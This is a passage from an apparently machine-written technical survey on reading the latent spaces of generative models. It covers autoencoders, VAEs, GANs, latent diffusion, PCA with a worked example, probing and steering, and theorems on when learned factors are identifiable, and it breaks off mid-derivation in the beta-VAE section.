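# Interpretability of Compressed Latent Spaces in Generative Models, and What Dimensionality Reduction Shows About What a Model Has Learned

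## What a latent space is and what it would mean to read one

A generative model is a program that makes new images, text or other data. It produces each output from an internal list of numbers, called the output's code, and the space of these codes is the model's latent space. Codes are often much shorter than the data they represent, which is why people hope to read them. Five numbers are easier to look at than four thousand pixels, but they may not mean anything to a person.

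### From 4,096 pixels to five numbers

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a set of pictures for testing this kind of model. Each picture is black and white, measures 64 by 64 pixels, and shows a single white shape. A program drew them by varying five factors (properties that differ across the data): shape (square, ellipse or heart), size (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination occurs exactly once, so there are 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 pictures. Although each picture has 4,096 pixels, anyone who knows how the program draws them can specify one with five values.

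An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learns a short description of a picture without being given the recipe. The encoder $E$ turns the 4,096 pixel values of a picture $x$ into five numbers, $z = E(x)$, and the decoder $D$ turns those five numbers back into 4,096 pixel values. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt picture match the original, for instance by lowering the average of $\|x - D(E(x))\|^2$, the squared pixel-by-pixel difference. The five-number layer in the middle is called the bottleneck. The decoder receives only these five numbers, and this narrowness stops the network from simply copying its input, as *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used this arrangement, with five latent numbers to match the five factors.

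The training loss compares only pictures with pictures. Although there are five factors and five latent numbers, the loss has no term that requires the first number to represent size and the second to represent horizontal position. It isn't even obvious what a one-to-one match would look like, because each latent number varies along a line, while shape is a category and rotation returns to its starting point after a full turn.

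The plain autoencoder also makes a poor generator. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that nothing prevents its codes from collapsing into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and that a point from an empty region decodes to meaningless output. Decoding five random numbers may therefore produce no recognisable shape.

### Where the code sits in image models

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, is an attempt to fill those gaps. Its encoder puts out a small cloud instead of a point: for each latent number $j$, a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$. During training the program draws a random $\epsilon_j$ from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and passes $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\epsilon_j$ to the decoder. The loss has two parts:

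$$\text{loss}(x) = \underbrace{-\log p(x \mid z)}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \; + \; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)}_{\text{penalty}}$$

with the reconstruction error averaged over the random draws. For black-and-white pictures the decoder puts out, for each pixel, a probability that the pixel is white. The reconstruction error adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to each pixel's true colour. A coin-flip guess costs 0.69 per pixel, and a correct guess at 99% costs 0.01.

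The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case the encoder's cloud from the standard normal. It is zero when $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$. If the encoder produces that same cloud for every picture, the latent number carries no information. Encoding a value more precisely increases the penalty. For example, a latent number with $\mu_j = 2$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$ adds about 3.8 to the loss. Storing a property in the code therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the pixel error by more than it increases the penalty. Storing the position of a large square easily does this, but storing a slight turn of a small, nearly round ellipse might not.

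Because the penalty pulls every cloud towards the same central region, the clouds tend to overlap and leave fewer holes, so a random draw from the standard normal is more likely to decode to something sensible. *Advances in Variational Inference* notes that a VAE becomes a plain autoencoder when the noise is set to zero and the penalty is removed. In a VAE, "the code" of a picture usually refers to the list of means.

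The penalty comes from a probability calculation. The designer assumes that each picture arose in two steps, a draw of $z$ from the standard normal and then a draw of the picture given $z$, and wants to raise the probability of the training pictures under this assumption. Computing that probability exactly would require integrating over every possible code, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives a lower bound to use instead. The negative of the loss can never exceed the log-probability of the data, so lowering the loss raises a guaranteed minimum for that log-probability. For each picture, the gap between the two is the KL divergence between the encoder's cloud and the true distribution of codes for that picture.

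A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder at all. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The discriminator $D$ (not the decoder from before) takes in a picture and puts out the probability that it is real. Training looks for

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right],$$

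that is, the discriminator's settings change so as to tell real from generated pictures, and the generator's settings change so as to make that harder. No real image ever enters the generator; its only training signal, as the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) stresses, comes by way of the discriminator.

The code in a GAN is the generator's input. A generated picture has a known code because the program sampled that code to make it, but a real photograph has none until somebody searches for an input that reproduces it. In a basic GAN, the designer fixes the distribution of codes in advance, so a scatterplot of the codes shows only the designer's choice. The model learns the mapping from codes to pictures.

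Latent diffusion works in two stages. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, first trained an autoencoder whose code is a grid with height, width and a few channels, instead of a single row of numbers. In one variant, a slight KL penalty, much like a VAE's, keeps the codes from spreading without limit. They then trained a second network to predict the random noise added to a code, scoring its predictions by squared error. To make a new picture, the program starts from a grid of pure noise, removes noise step by step, and runs the decoder once at the end.

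The compression here is mild. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, gives the example of a 256 × 256 colour image encoded as a 64 × 64 × 4 grid. The grid has 16,384 numbers instead of the image's 196,608, a twelvefold reduction, compared with more than eight-hundredfold for the five-number autoencoder. Rombach and colleagues chose mild compression so that their autoencoder would discard only detail that viewers would hardly notice and leave the composition of the scene to the diffusion network. The code still resembles a small picture, and Schaerf compares decoding it to decompressing a JPEG file.

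People also use "latent space" to mean a diffusion model's starting noise, the numerical form of the text prompt, or the inner layers of the denoising network, which take new values at every step. In the common U-Net design, long-range connections carry some information around the narrowest layer, so that layer is not a bottleneck like an autoencoder's, which all the information must pass through. A claim to have read "the latent space" of a diffusion model is therefore incomplete without specifying which one was read.

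### When the analyst does the compressing

Schaerf writes that "latent space" strictly refers to the representation at a bottleneck layer, but many people use it for the representation at any layer. Language models have a latent space mainly in the looser sense, because ordinary ones have no bottleneck that narrows the representation to a few numbers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In large models, this list contains thousands of numbers.

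Training also shapes these lists differently in image and language models. According to Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *The Latent Space*, a reconstruction goal ties the codes of image models to the visual signal, whereas a language model's hidden states serve to predict the next token, with no explicit constraint on their geometry. They add that single dimensions don't correspond straightforwardly to anything a person would name. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

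So the analyst usually runs many texts through the model, records an activation for each, and then compresses the activations into a two- or three-dimensional picture called a projection. The projection isn't part of the model, so deleting it doesn't change what the model writes, whereas blanking one of the autoencoder's five numbers can change the rebuilt picture. The projection also depends on which texts and projection method the analyst chose.

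The most common method is principal component analysis (PCA). *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) explains its purpose with a ball on a spring. The ball moves back and forth along one line, but an experimenter who doesn't know this films it with three cameras at odd angles and gets six numbers per frame. PCA computes new axes as weighted sums of the old ones, with the first chosen to capture as much of the spread in the data as possible. For the spring, the first new axis should recover the line of motion.

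Four points in the plane are enough to show every step: (13, 23), (7, 17), (11, 19) and (9, 21).

1. Centre the data. The mean is (10, 20), and subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).
2. Compute the covariance matrix. The variance of the first coordinate is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, and the second has the same. The covariance, the average product of the two coordinates, is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. The matrix is $C = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}$. (Many programs divide by one less than the number of points, which leaves the shares in step 4 unchanged.)
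3. Find the eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying $C$ by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The eigenvalues, or stretch factors, are 9 and 1, and each equals the variance of the points along its direction.
4. Rank the directions and compute the explained variance. The diagonal (1, 1) holds 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the total.
5. Project. Each centred point's coordinate on the first component is its dot product with $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives 4.24, −4.24, 0 and 0.

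The last two coordinates are equal, so the distinct points (11, 19) and (9, 21) fall on the same spot in the one-dimensional picture, even though it keeps 90% of the variance. The average squared error from replacing each point by its projection is (0 + 0 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1, which is the eigenvalue of the direction left out. This holds in general, and Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, describes keeping the most variance and minimizing reconstruction error as two formulations of one problem. Marchetti also warns that high explained variance does not prove that a two-dimensional scatterplot is faithful, because PCA fits a flat surface and the data may lie on a curved one.

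The arithmetic is the same for activations, except that the covariance matrix has thousands of rows. Two choices matter more here than in the toy case. The first is whether to rescale the coordinates. If a few have much larger values than the rest, they dominate the first components, so analysts often rescale all coordinates to equal variance beforehand, a step that *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) describes. The second is whether to rank components by variance at all. Shlens states that PCA assumes large variance marks the interesting structure. That is reasonable for a spring and a decent camera, but in a language model, a property that strongly affects the output could lie along a direction with little variance, and a plot of the top two components would omit it. Nonlinear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighbouring points together, involve different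 choices.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Ross and colleagues observe that there is no firm consensus on how to measure interpretability. This is partly because the word covers at least three different properties, and a code can have one without the others.

The most demanding idea is that every axis has a meaning a person can name. For example, increasing one number might make a shape grow, while increasing another might move it to the right. A code in which each number tracks one factor and no other is called "disentangled". Checking for this normally means comparing the latent numbers with the factors that generated the data, which, as Ross and colleagues point out, is possible only when those factors are known. They are known for dSprites but generally not for a collection of photographs.

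People who talk about reading a latent space often mean only that some direction or region of it has a meaning they can name. Suppose an encoder outputs $z_1$ = size + horizontal position and $z_2$ = size − horizontal position. Neither number has a simple name, but a step along the diagonal (1, 1) changes only size, and a step along (1, −1) changes only position. The space is therefore orderly when described along those diagonals. Schaerf gives a more realistic example, a direction with colour images at one end and black-and-white images at the other. Moving the code of a black-and-white picture toward the colour end would give nearly the same picture in colour. A region can also have a meaning, such as a cluster of codes that all decode to hearts.

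In the weakest sense, a latent space is readable if a trained program can extract information from it. The program is usually small and fitted to codes with known labels. For example, an encoder with five latent values could make an even number of them positive for hearts and an odd number positive for other shapes. Hearts would occupy 16 of the 32 possible sign patterns, and flipping any one sign in a heart's pattern would give a pattern for another shape. No axis, direction or compact region would correspond to hearts, and a scatterplot of any two values could show hearts and squares mixed together. A program with enough labelled examples could still learn the rule and identify every heart. But the code would be opaque to a person looking at it, so good extraction scores are weak evidence that people can read a latent space.

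### Present, used, understood

A clear name for a direction does not show what the model does with it. Analysts can make three claims about size in the five-number code, each of which needs its own evidence: that the code contains information about size, that the model uses that information, and that the model has the concept a person would call size.

The standard tool for testing presence is a linear probe, a simple predictor of the form $w \cdot z + b$. The analyst fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on codes whose size label is known, then checks the predictions on codes left out of the fitting. Presence is a modest claim, because the raw pixels also contain the size, and an encoder cannot add information about a picture that the picture lacked. But an encoder can change how complex a predictor must be to recover the size. Analysts keep the probe linear for this reason, since a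 more powerful predictor that succeeds may have done most of the computation itself.

A probe can also succeed on information that the decoder ignores. An encoder could store size in both the first and fourth numbers of the code, while the decoder responds only to the first. A probe on the fourth number would predict size very well, but changing that number would not change the picture. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the code and observe the output.

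With image models, the usual method is a traversal, a row of outputs made by changing one latent number or direction in steps while holding the rest fixed. In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), for example, the researchers encoded a picture, moved one latent number over a range of three standard deviations around the prior mean of zero, kept the others at their encoded values, and decoded each version. The counterpart in language models is steering. The analyst adds a multiple of some direction $v$ to an activation $h$, so that the model continues from $h + \alpha v$, and compares the resulting text with what the model writes without the change.

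Showing that a model uses the information in a representation is easier at a true bottleneck than inside a language model. If an autoencoder rebuilds every shape at its correct size, information about size must have passed through the five numbers, because the decoder receives no other input. In a language model, information can take many parallel routes, through the activations of other tokens and through later layers. A direction can carry information that no later computation depends on, and when an analyst removes a direction that did matter, other parts of the network may compensate.

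Even if a probe can predict size from a direction and a traversal along it makes the shape grow, "size" may be the wrong name for that direction. For any given shape in dSprites, a larger size setting also means more white pixels, so a direction that tracked the amount of white would behave almost identically on the training pictures. Distinguishing the two requires pictures in which a large shape has little white, such as a large hollow outline. If the encoder places the outline among the small shapes, "amount of white" is the better description. Similarly, a direction that separates happy from angry product reviews might track the writer's mood or only a few words like "love" and "terrible". A sarcastic review in which an unhappy customer uses cheerful words can help distinguish these possibilities.

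## Mathematical results on whether training fixes the meaning of each axis

The code from the previous section that mixes size and position loses no information, so a decoder that undoes the mixing will rebuild every picture as well as one that receives the two separately. Whether a person can read the axes of a trained model therefore depends on whether something in the data or the training favours giving each factor its own axis. Factors are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes, such as reordering them or measuring one on a different scale. In general, the data alone do not determine them. The usual VAE favours particular axes, apparently by accident. Theorists have found several sets of assumptions that would determine the factors, but most of these assumptions are hard or impossible to check on photographs or text.

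### A rotation that leaves the data unchanged

The problem already appears in the simplest generative model with a code, $x = Wz + \text{noise}$. Let the code hold two independent standard normal numbers, size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, and let $x$ hold two measurements of each picture, the area of the shape and its average grey level. The noise is equally strong in every direction. Suppose that

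$$W = \begin{pmatrix}3 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

so that one unit of size moves the area by 3 and one unit of brightness moves the grey level by 1. Now turn the latent space by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad WR = \begin{pmatrix}2.12 & -2.12\\ 0.71 & 0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the model with $WR$, the code of the same picture is $z' = R^\top z$, which means

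$$z'_1 = \frac{\text{size} + \text{brightness}}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{\text{brightness} - \text{size}}{\sqrt2}.$$

A large, bright shape with size 1 and brightness 1 gets the code (1.41, 0), and a large, dark one with brightness −1 gets (0, −1.41). Raising $z'_1$ makes a shape both larger and brighter.

No amount of data can distinguish the two models. Both produce normally distributed measurements with mean zero, so their distributions can differ only in covariance. Apart from the noise, which is the same in both, the covariance is $WW^\top$ in one model and $WRR^\top W^\top$ in the other, and these are equal because $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix. For example, the variance of the area is $3^2 = 9$ before the rotation and $2.12^2 + 2.12^2 \approx 9$ after it. The mixed latent numbers are also independent and standard normal, so the codes don't distinguish the models either. *Disentanglement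 as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) gives the best-fitting matrix as $U(\Lambda - \sigma^2 I)^{1/2}R$, where $U$ holds the leading principal components of the data, $\Lambda$ holds their variances, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $R$ can be any rotation or reflection.

After the rotation, the individual axes are no longer readable, but size still corresponds to a single direction, and a linear probe recovers it exactly as $(z'_1 - z'_2)/\sqrt2$.

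The problem arises partly from the normal distribution, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre and so looks the same from every angle. Two independent factors with uniform distributions instead fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which one coordinate must be close to zero when the other is at its extreme, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. Linear independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this effect. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) explains that independent factors are identifiable when they are not normally distributed and the map from factors to data is linear and loses no information. This result does not cover the decoders of image models, which are far from linear.

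### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for unrestricted nonlinear models, independence does not fix the axes, whatever distribution the factors have. The theorem assumes more than one factor and that the factors are independent, so their density factorises as $p(z) = p(z_1)\cdots p(z_d)$. Infinitely many invertible functions $f$ then give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though almost everywhere each entry of $f(z)$ changes with each of the original factors.

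The proof builds such a function in four steps.

1. Replace the value of each factor by the share of values that lie below it. Each factor now has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each share by the standard normal value with the same share below it. The factors are now independent standard normals.
3. Multiply by a rotation matrix that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard normals, and each one mixes all the factors.
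4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distribution.

Suppose size and brightness are both uniform between 0 and 1, and a picture has the values (0.84, 0.50). Step 2 gives (1, 0), the 45-degree turn gives (0.71, −0.71), and converting back to the 0-to-1 scale gives the new code (0.76, 0.24). If only the brightness rises, to 0.84, the new code becomes (0.92, 0.50), so changing one factor changes both numbers.

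A second model can use $f(z)$ as its code, with a decoder that first undoes $f$, and produce the same pictures with the same probabilities. A learning method that receives only pictures cannot distinguish the two models, so even if its code matches the factors of one perfectly, that code is entangled with respect to the other. Hyvärinen and Pajunen published a similar result for nonlinear ICA in 1999. The newer proof also explicitly constructs a model in which every latent number is mixed with every other. Locatello and colleagues expect a version for dependent factors, but their theorem doesn't cover these, or categories such as shape, which have no density.

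The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models. It does not prevent a particular network, loss and training procedure from settling on the original decoder, which is usually simpler than one that must first undo $f$. Locatello and colleagues call such built-in tendencies inductive biases, and point out that the data must also come from factors that suit them. They then trained more than 12,000 models to test whether existing methods had inductive biases that worked.

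### Why a VAE's axes are not arbitrary

The VAE has one such preference. Its encoder outputs a cloud with a separate spread $\sigma_j$ for each latent number, but it cannot tilt the cloud because the covariance matrix is diagonal. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the alignment of VAE codes to this restriction, which they assume designers adopted for computational convenience. If the encoder could produce clouds of any shape, rotating the codes and clouds together would leave the loss unchanged, because the decoder could reverse the rotation. An encoder that cannot tilt its clouds cannot always produce the rotated ones, so a rotation can change the loss.

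The size-and-brightness model shows how this selects axes.

1. Noise in the code causes errors in the output. Noise with spread $\sigma_1$ on size adds an average squared error of $\sigma_1^2$ times the squared length of the first column of $W$. The total is $9\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$.
2. Shrinking the clouds reduces this error but raises the KL penalty. When the spreads are small, the penalty depends on them almost entirely through $-\log\sigma_1 - \log\sigma_2$, so a fixed penalty means a fixed product $\sigma_1\sigma_2$. Let the product be 0.01.
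3. The cheapest division makes the two contributions equal, with $\sigma_1 = 0.058$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.173$. Size gets more precision because it matters more for the output. The total error is 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06.
4. In the rotated model, both columns of $WR$ have squared length 5. The total is $5\sigma_1^2 + 5\sigma_2^2$, and its lowest value is 0.10, at $\sigma_1 = \sigma_2 = 0.1$.

At the same penalty, the mixed code has two-thirds more error. Rolínek and colleagues give an example with a more complicated decoder, where a 45-degree rotation raises the error from 24.5 to 52.4 in arbitrary units.

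In general, the lowest error depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the area of the parallelogram formed by the two columns, which is 3 in this example. The product of the lengths equals that area if the columns are perpendicular (3 × 1 = 3) and is larger otherwise (√5 × √5 = 5). Training therefore pushes towards perpendicular columns, which in the linear case are the directions PCA finds.

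A real decoder is nonlinear, so the argument applies at each code separately, with $W$ replaced by the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent number. Rolínek and colleagues proved that, at a fixed penalty, the spreads and local rotations that minimise the noise error make the columns of $J$ perpendicular at every training picture. The proof assumes that each latent number is either precise or switched off, meaning the encoder fills it with noise and the decoder ignores it. In their runs, the simplified penalty that follows from this assumption stayed within 3% of the true one for more than 90% of training. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) also concludes that the columns are perpendicular, using a different derivation.

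Experiments support the mechanism. On dSprites, Rolínek and colleagues trained a β-VAE, a VAE whose penalty carries an extra weight β, and it scored 0.33 on a disentanglement scale from 0 to 1. A version with tilted clouds scored 0.12, about the same as a plain autoencoder at 0.09. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) tested the mechanism more directly by letting the cloud take almost any shape while keeping the same pull towards independent latent numbers. The mutual information gap, which measures how much more informative the best latent number for a factor is than the second best, fell from 0.11 to 0.04 on dSprites and from 0.23 to 0.06 on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes. If independence aligned the axes, the added freedom should have raised the gap, because the codes could match the standard normal better.

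There are at least three reasons to expect a score as poor as 0.33 even with the mechanism at work. One is that two factors can have equally large effects on the data. If brightness also moved its measurement by 3, the columns would stay perpendicular and equally long at every angle, and the error would be the same for all rotations. Something like this happens in dSprites, where a small step sideways changes the picture of a square by the same amount as a small step upwards, so the local argument gives no reason to choose horizontal and vertical position over the two diagonals.

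The pressure is also indirect. For a VAE with normally distributed output noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Allen gives the exact condition for the best cloud around a picture's code:

$$\Sigma_x^{-1} = I + \frac{1}{\beta\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[J^\top J - (x - D(z))^\top H\right],$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the cloud, $D(z)$ is the decoded picture and $H$ holds the decoder's second derivatives. An untilted cloud can meet this condition only if the right-hand side is diagonal. But the right-hand side is an average over the whole cloud of a difference between two terms, so it can be diagonal while latent numbers still interfere at individual points. Allen suggests this as a reason why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently. A larger β widens the clouds and spreads the constraint over more of the latent space, at the price of blurrier pictures.

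Perpendicular effects alone do not guarantee independent factors. Allen proves that full disentanglement, in which the factors are independent and each follows one axis, requires both perpendicular columns and, for each latent number, an effect whose strength depends only on that number. If both conditions hold and certain ties do not occur, the factors can be identified up to order and sign. Size and brightness in real pictures fail the second condition because brightening a large shape changes more pixels than brightening a small one.

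### Labels that shift the factors

Another way around the impossibility theorem is to give the learner information about each picture. Suppose a collection records whether each photograph was taken indoors or outdoors. Size has variance 1.5 and brightness 0.5 indoors, and these values are swapped outdoors. In the pooled collection, the mixtures $z'_1$ and $z'_2$ are uncorrelated and look as good as the true factors. But their covariance is (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5 within the indoor photographs and +0.5 within the outdoor ones. Size and brightness are uncorrelated in both groups, so the labels allow the learner to distinguish them from the rotated mixtures.

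Khemakhem and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem for VAEs in 2020. As *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarises it, the distribution of the code must depend on an observed condition and belong to an exponential family (a broad class that includes the normal distributions), and the decoder must map different codes to different pictures. If the condition also changes the distributions in enough different ways, each factor is identifiable up to order and a possibly nonlinear change of scale. The condition doesn't have to be a descriptive label. For example, *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) relies only on knowing which recordings came from the same physical system.

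Class labels can also help fix the meaning of each axis. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses the example of sharks and turtles. Both classes involve the ocean, but only sharks involve the concept "predator" and only turtles involve "shell". Under technical conditions on how the classes influence the concepts, the concepts unique to one class can be separated from those of the other. The guarantee applies to each pair of classes separately, so it can still hold for some concepts when the classes are too similar to separate others. Identifying concepts that never vary with class, such as lighting, requires a further assumption.

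Labels are easy to find, since photographs often come with a time and place, and texts with authors, dates and languages. Anyone can check that the data differ between labels, but the theorems also require the hidden factors to be independent within each label, which nobody can check without already having the factors. That assumption often looks false. Wingspan and body size, for example, are still correlated among photographs labelled "bird". The requirement on the decoder is also doubtful, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn and a photograph doesn't show the colour of an object hidden behind another.

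### Sharp edges in the distribution of the factors

An assumption about the density of the factors can replace labels. Suppose a street lamp switches on whenever daylight falls below a certain level. Scenes just darker than that level are then rare, so the density of brightness drops abruptly there, whatever the size of the objects in view. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja et al., 2025) builds on a theorem about such jumps. If every factor has jumps at fixed values, regardless of the other factors, the jumps form a grid in the space of factors. A smooth, invertible generator can bend this grid but cannot erase it, so a learning algorithm can search for the map that straightens it.

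This approach works for correlated factors and needs no labels, but it identifies only which cell of the grid a picture belongs to. For instance, it recovers whether the scene's brightness is above or below the lamp's threshold, but not the exact brightness.

Barin Pacela and colleagues count it as an advantage that a jump in the density shows up in a small neighbourhood of points, whereas many other assumptions concern the whole distribution. In principle, then, someone could look for a jump. In practice, density estimates are unreliable in high dimensions, so their method examines latent numbers singly and in pairs. The estimate also smooths every jump into a steep slope, so with a finite set of photographs, a real jump would look the same as a density that is merely steep. For text, it isn't clear what the jumps would be, except perhaps where a style guide or length limit imposes one.

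### Factors with separate effects on the output

Several recent theorems make few or no assumptions about how factors are distributed and instead constrain how the factors affect the output. Simon and colleagues assume that the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular, a property the VAE encourages by accident, and that all combinations of factor values can occur. The factors may still be correlated. For example, altitude and temperature usually are, but a heated room on a high mountain combines high altitude with warmth.

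Their example is a ball on a rectangular field. Its position can be given as $(x, y)$ or as distance and angle from a corner, and in both descriptions the two coordinates move the ball in perpendicular directions. Every $x$ can occur with every $y$, but the largest distances occur only at angles that point to the far corner, so of the two descriptions only $(x, y)$ satisfies the assumption. For javelin throws, which land in a wedge at some distance from the thrower, distance and angle would satisfy it instead. Under these assumptions, plus a technical one that rules out interactions visible only when several factors change together, the factors are identifiable up to order and a separate rescaling of each.

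Simon and colleagues tested this by training 720 models on artificial data. Models with the perpendicularity constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while models without it fitted the data equally well but failed to recover them. The result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. The function $f$ in the theorem's proof generally turns a decoder with perpendicular effects into one whose effects are not perpendicular, which the new assumption excludes.

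In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) look at which pixels each factor changes. Their strictest condition gives every factor its own pixels, as with objects that never overlap. A looser condition lets two factors share pixels as long as each also changes some pixels that the other doesn't, which allows for partial occlusion, shadows and reflections. With further conditions on how sparse the effects are, the looser condition also identifies the factors, whatever their distribution. Overall lighting violates the looser condition because it changes every pixel, including all the pixels that any object changes.

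*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) studies text-to-image diffusion models and assumes a hierarchy of concepts with few connections, in which a high-level concept such as "bicycle" selects a coherent arrangement of wheels, frame and handlebars. The paper proves that each concept is identifiable up to order and an invertible change of scale if the true hierarchy is the sparsest one that explains the data and the image retains all information about the concepts. It then imposes sparsity on the internal representations of existing models to extract concept graphs. The theorem supports reading those graphs as the true concepts only to the extent that its conditions hold.

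An analyst can compute a trained decoder's Jacobian and check whether its columns are perpendicular or sparse. The theorems also require the process that produced the photographs to meet the same condition, which this check cannot establish. The analyst also cannot determine whether all combinations can occur, since a combination missing from a million photographs may be impossible or only rare. Text poses a more basic difficulty because words do not change by small amounts, so a Jacobian with respect to the words does not exist. Arguments of this kind apply at best to the model's word probabilities or activations.

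### Encoders trained without a decoder

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) trains an encoder to give related inputs, such as neighbouring video frames, similar codes, without reconstructing the picture. One version, LeJEPA, also requires the codes as a whole to follow a standard normal distribution, which prevents the encoder from giving every input the same code.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that LeJEPA can recover the factors underlying the data without distortion. The proof assumes independent standard normal factors that change between related inputs according to $z^{+} = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 0.9$, a linear function of the factors has a correlation of 0.9 between related inputs, compared with 0.81 for a purely quadratic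 function and 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes the codes of the two inputs less alike, so the best encoder is linear in the factors and produces the code $Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

But $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection, so the theorem, like the linear example, does not fix the meaning of each axis. Linear probes could recover size and brightness perfectly from such a code even though single axes need not match either factor. Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse, that within the class of worlds they consider, a linear code is guaranteed only if the factors are normally distributed. In a simulated robot arm with two joints, a linear fit between the code and the joint angles explained 95% of the variance when the angles came from a normal distribution, but at most half when they came from the movements of a trained controller.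 Klindt and colleagues write that whether the real factors behind photographs are normal is "unknowable from observations alone", so they could test only a consequence, that linear probes should recover the factors. On photographs with annotated factors, linear probes reached an average accuracy of 68% from LeJEPA codes, compared with 56% from raw pixels.

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, try to remove the remaining rotation by using the latent numbers' effects on the output. Statistics of the codes can't detect this rotation, because rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged. Suppose one factor affects measurements A and B and another affects only C, for a total of three effects. After a 45-degree rotation mixes the factors, each latent number affects A, B and C, for a total of six. Searching for the rotation with the fewest effects therefore undoes the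 mixing. They prove that this recovers every factor up to order and sign if no two factors affect exactly the same set of measurements and no effects cancel by coincidence. This condition is weaker than the earlier sparsity conditions they compare it with, because the sets may overlap and one may contain another.

The condition is still strong for raw pixels, because a factor's set includes every pixel that it affects anywhere in the data. In dSprites, the shapes move across the frame, so size, horizontal position and vertical position all affect nearly the same pixels, and the search has little to distinguish them by. The exposure and colour tint of a photograph both affect every pixel, and the topic and tone of a text can each change almost any word. Measurements of individual objects would make the sets differ, but someone would first have to separate the objects.

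## Experiments on data whose factors are known

The impossibility theorem leaves open how often an ordinary training run happens to give each factor its own axis. To measure this, researchers generate pictures themselves so that they know the factors. With dSprites, for example, they train a model on the pictures alone, encode the pictures, and then compare the latent numbers with the recorded shapes, sizes, rotations and positions. Another common test set, Shapes3D (the 3DShapes of the previous section), shows one object in a coloured room. Its six factors are the object's size, shape and colour, the colours of the wall and floor, and the viewing angle.

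### A heavier penalty

These experiments usually start with the β-VAE, which multiplies the VAE's penalty by a weight β. In the earlier example, a latent number with mean 2 and spread 0.1 added about 3.8 to the loss; with β = 4 it adds about 15. If storing some property in that number lowers the reconstruction error by 10, it lowers the ordinary VAE's total loss but raises the β-VAE's. A heavy penalty therefore tends to remove small visual details from the code. *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) summarises the original experiments, in which larger values of β gave more disentangled codes and worse reconstructions.

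It is less obvious why a heavier penalty should separate the factors. Averaged over all pictures, the penalty is a sum of two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right) = I(x; z) + D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

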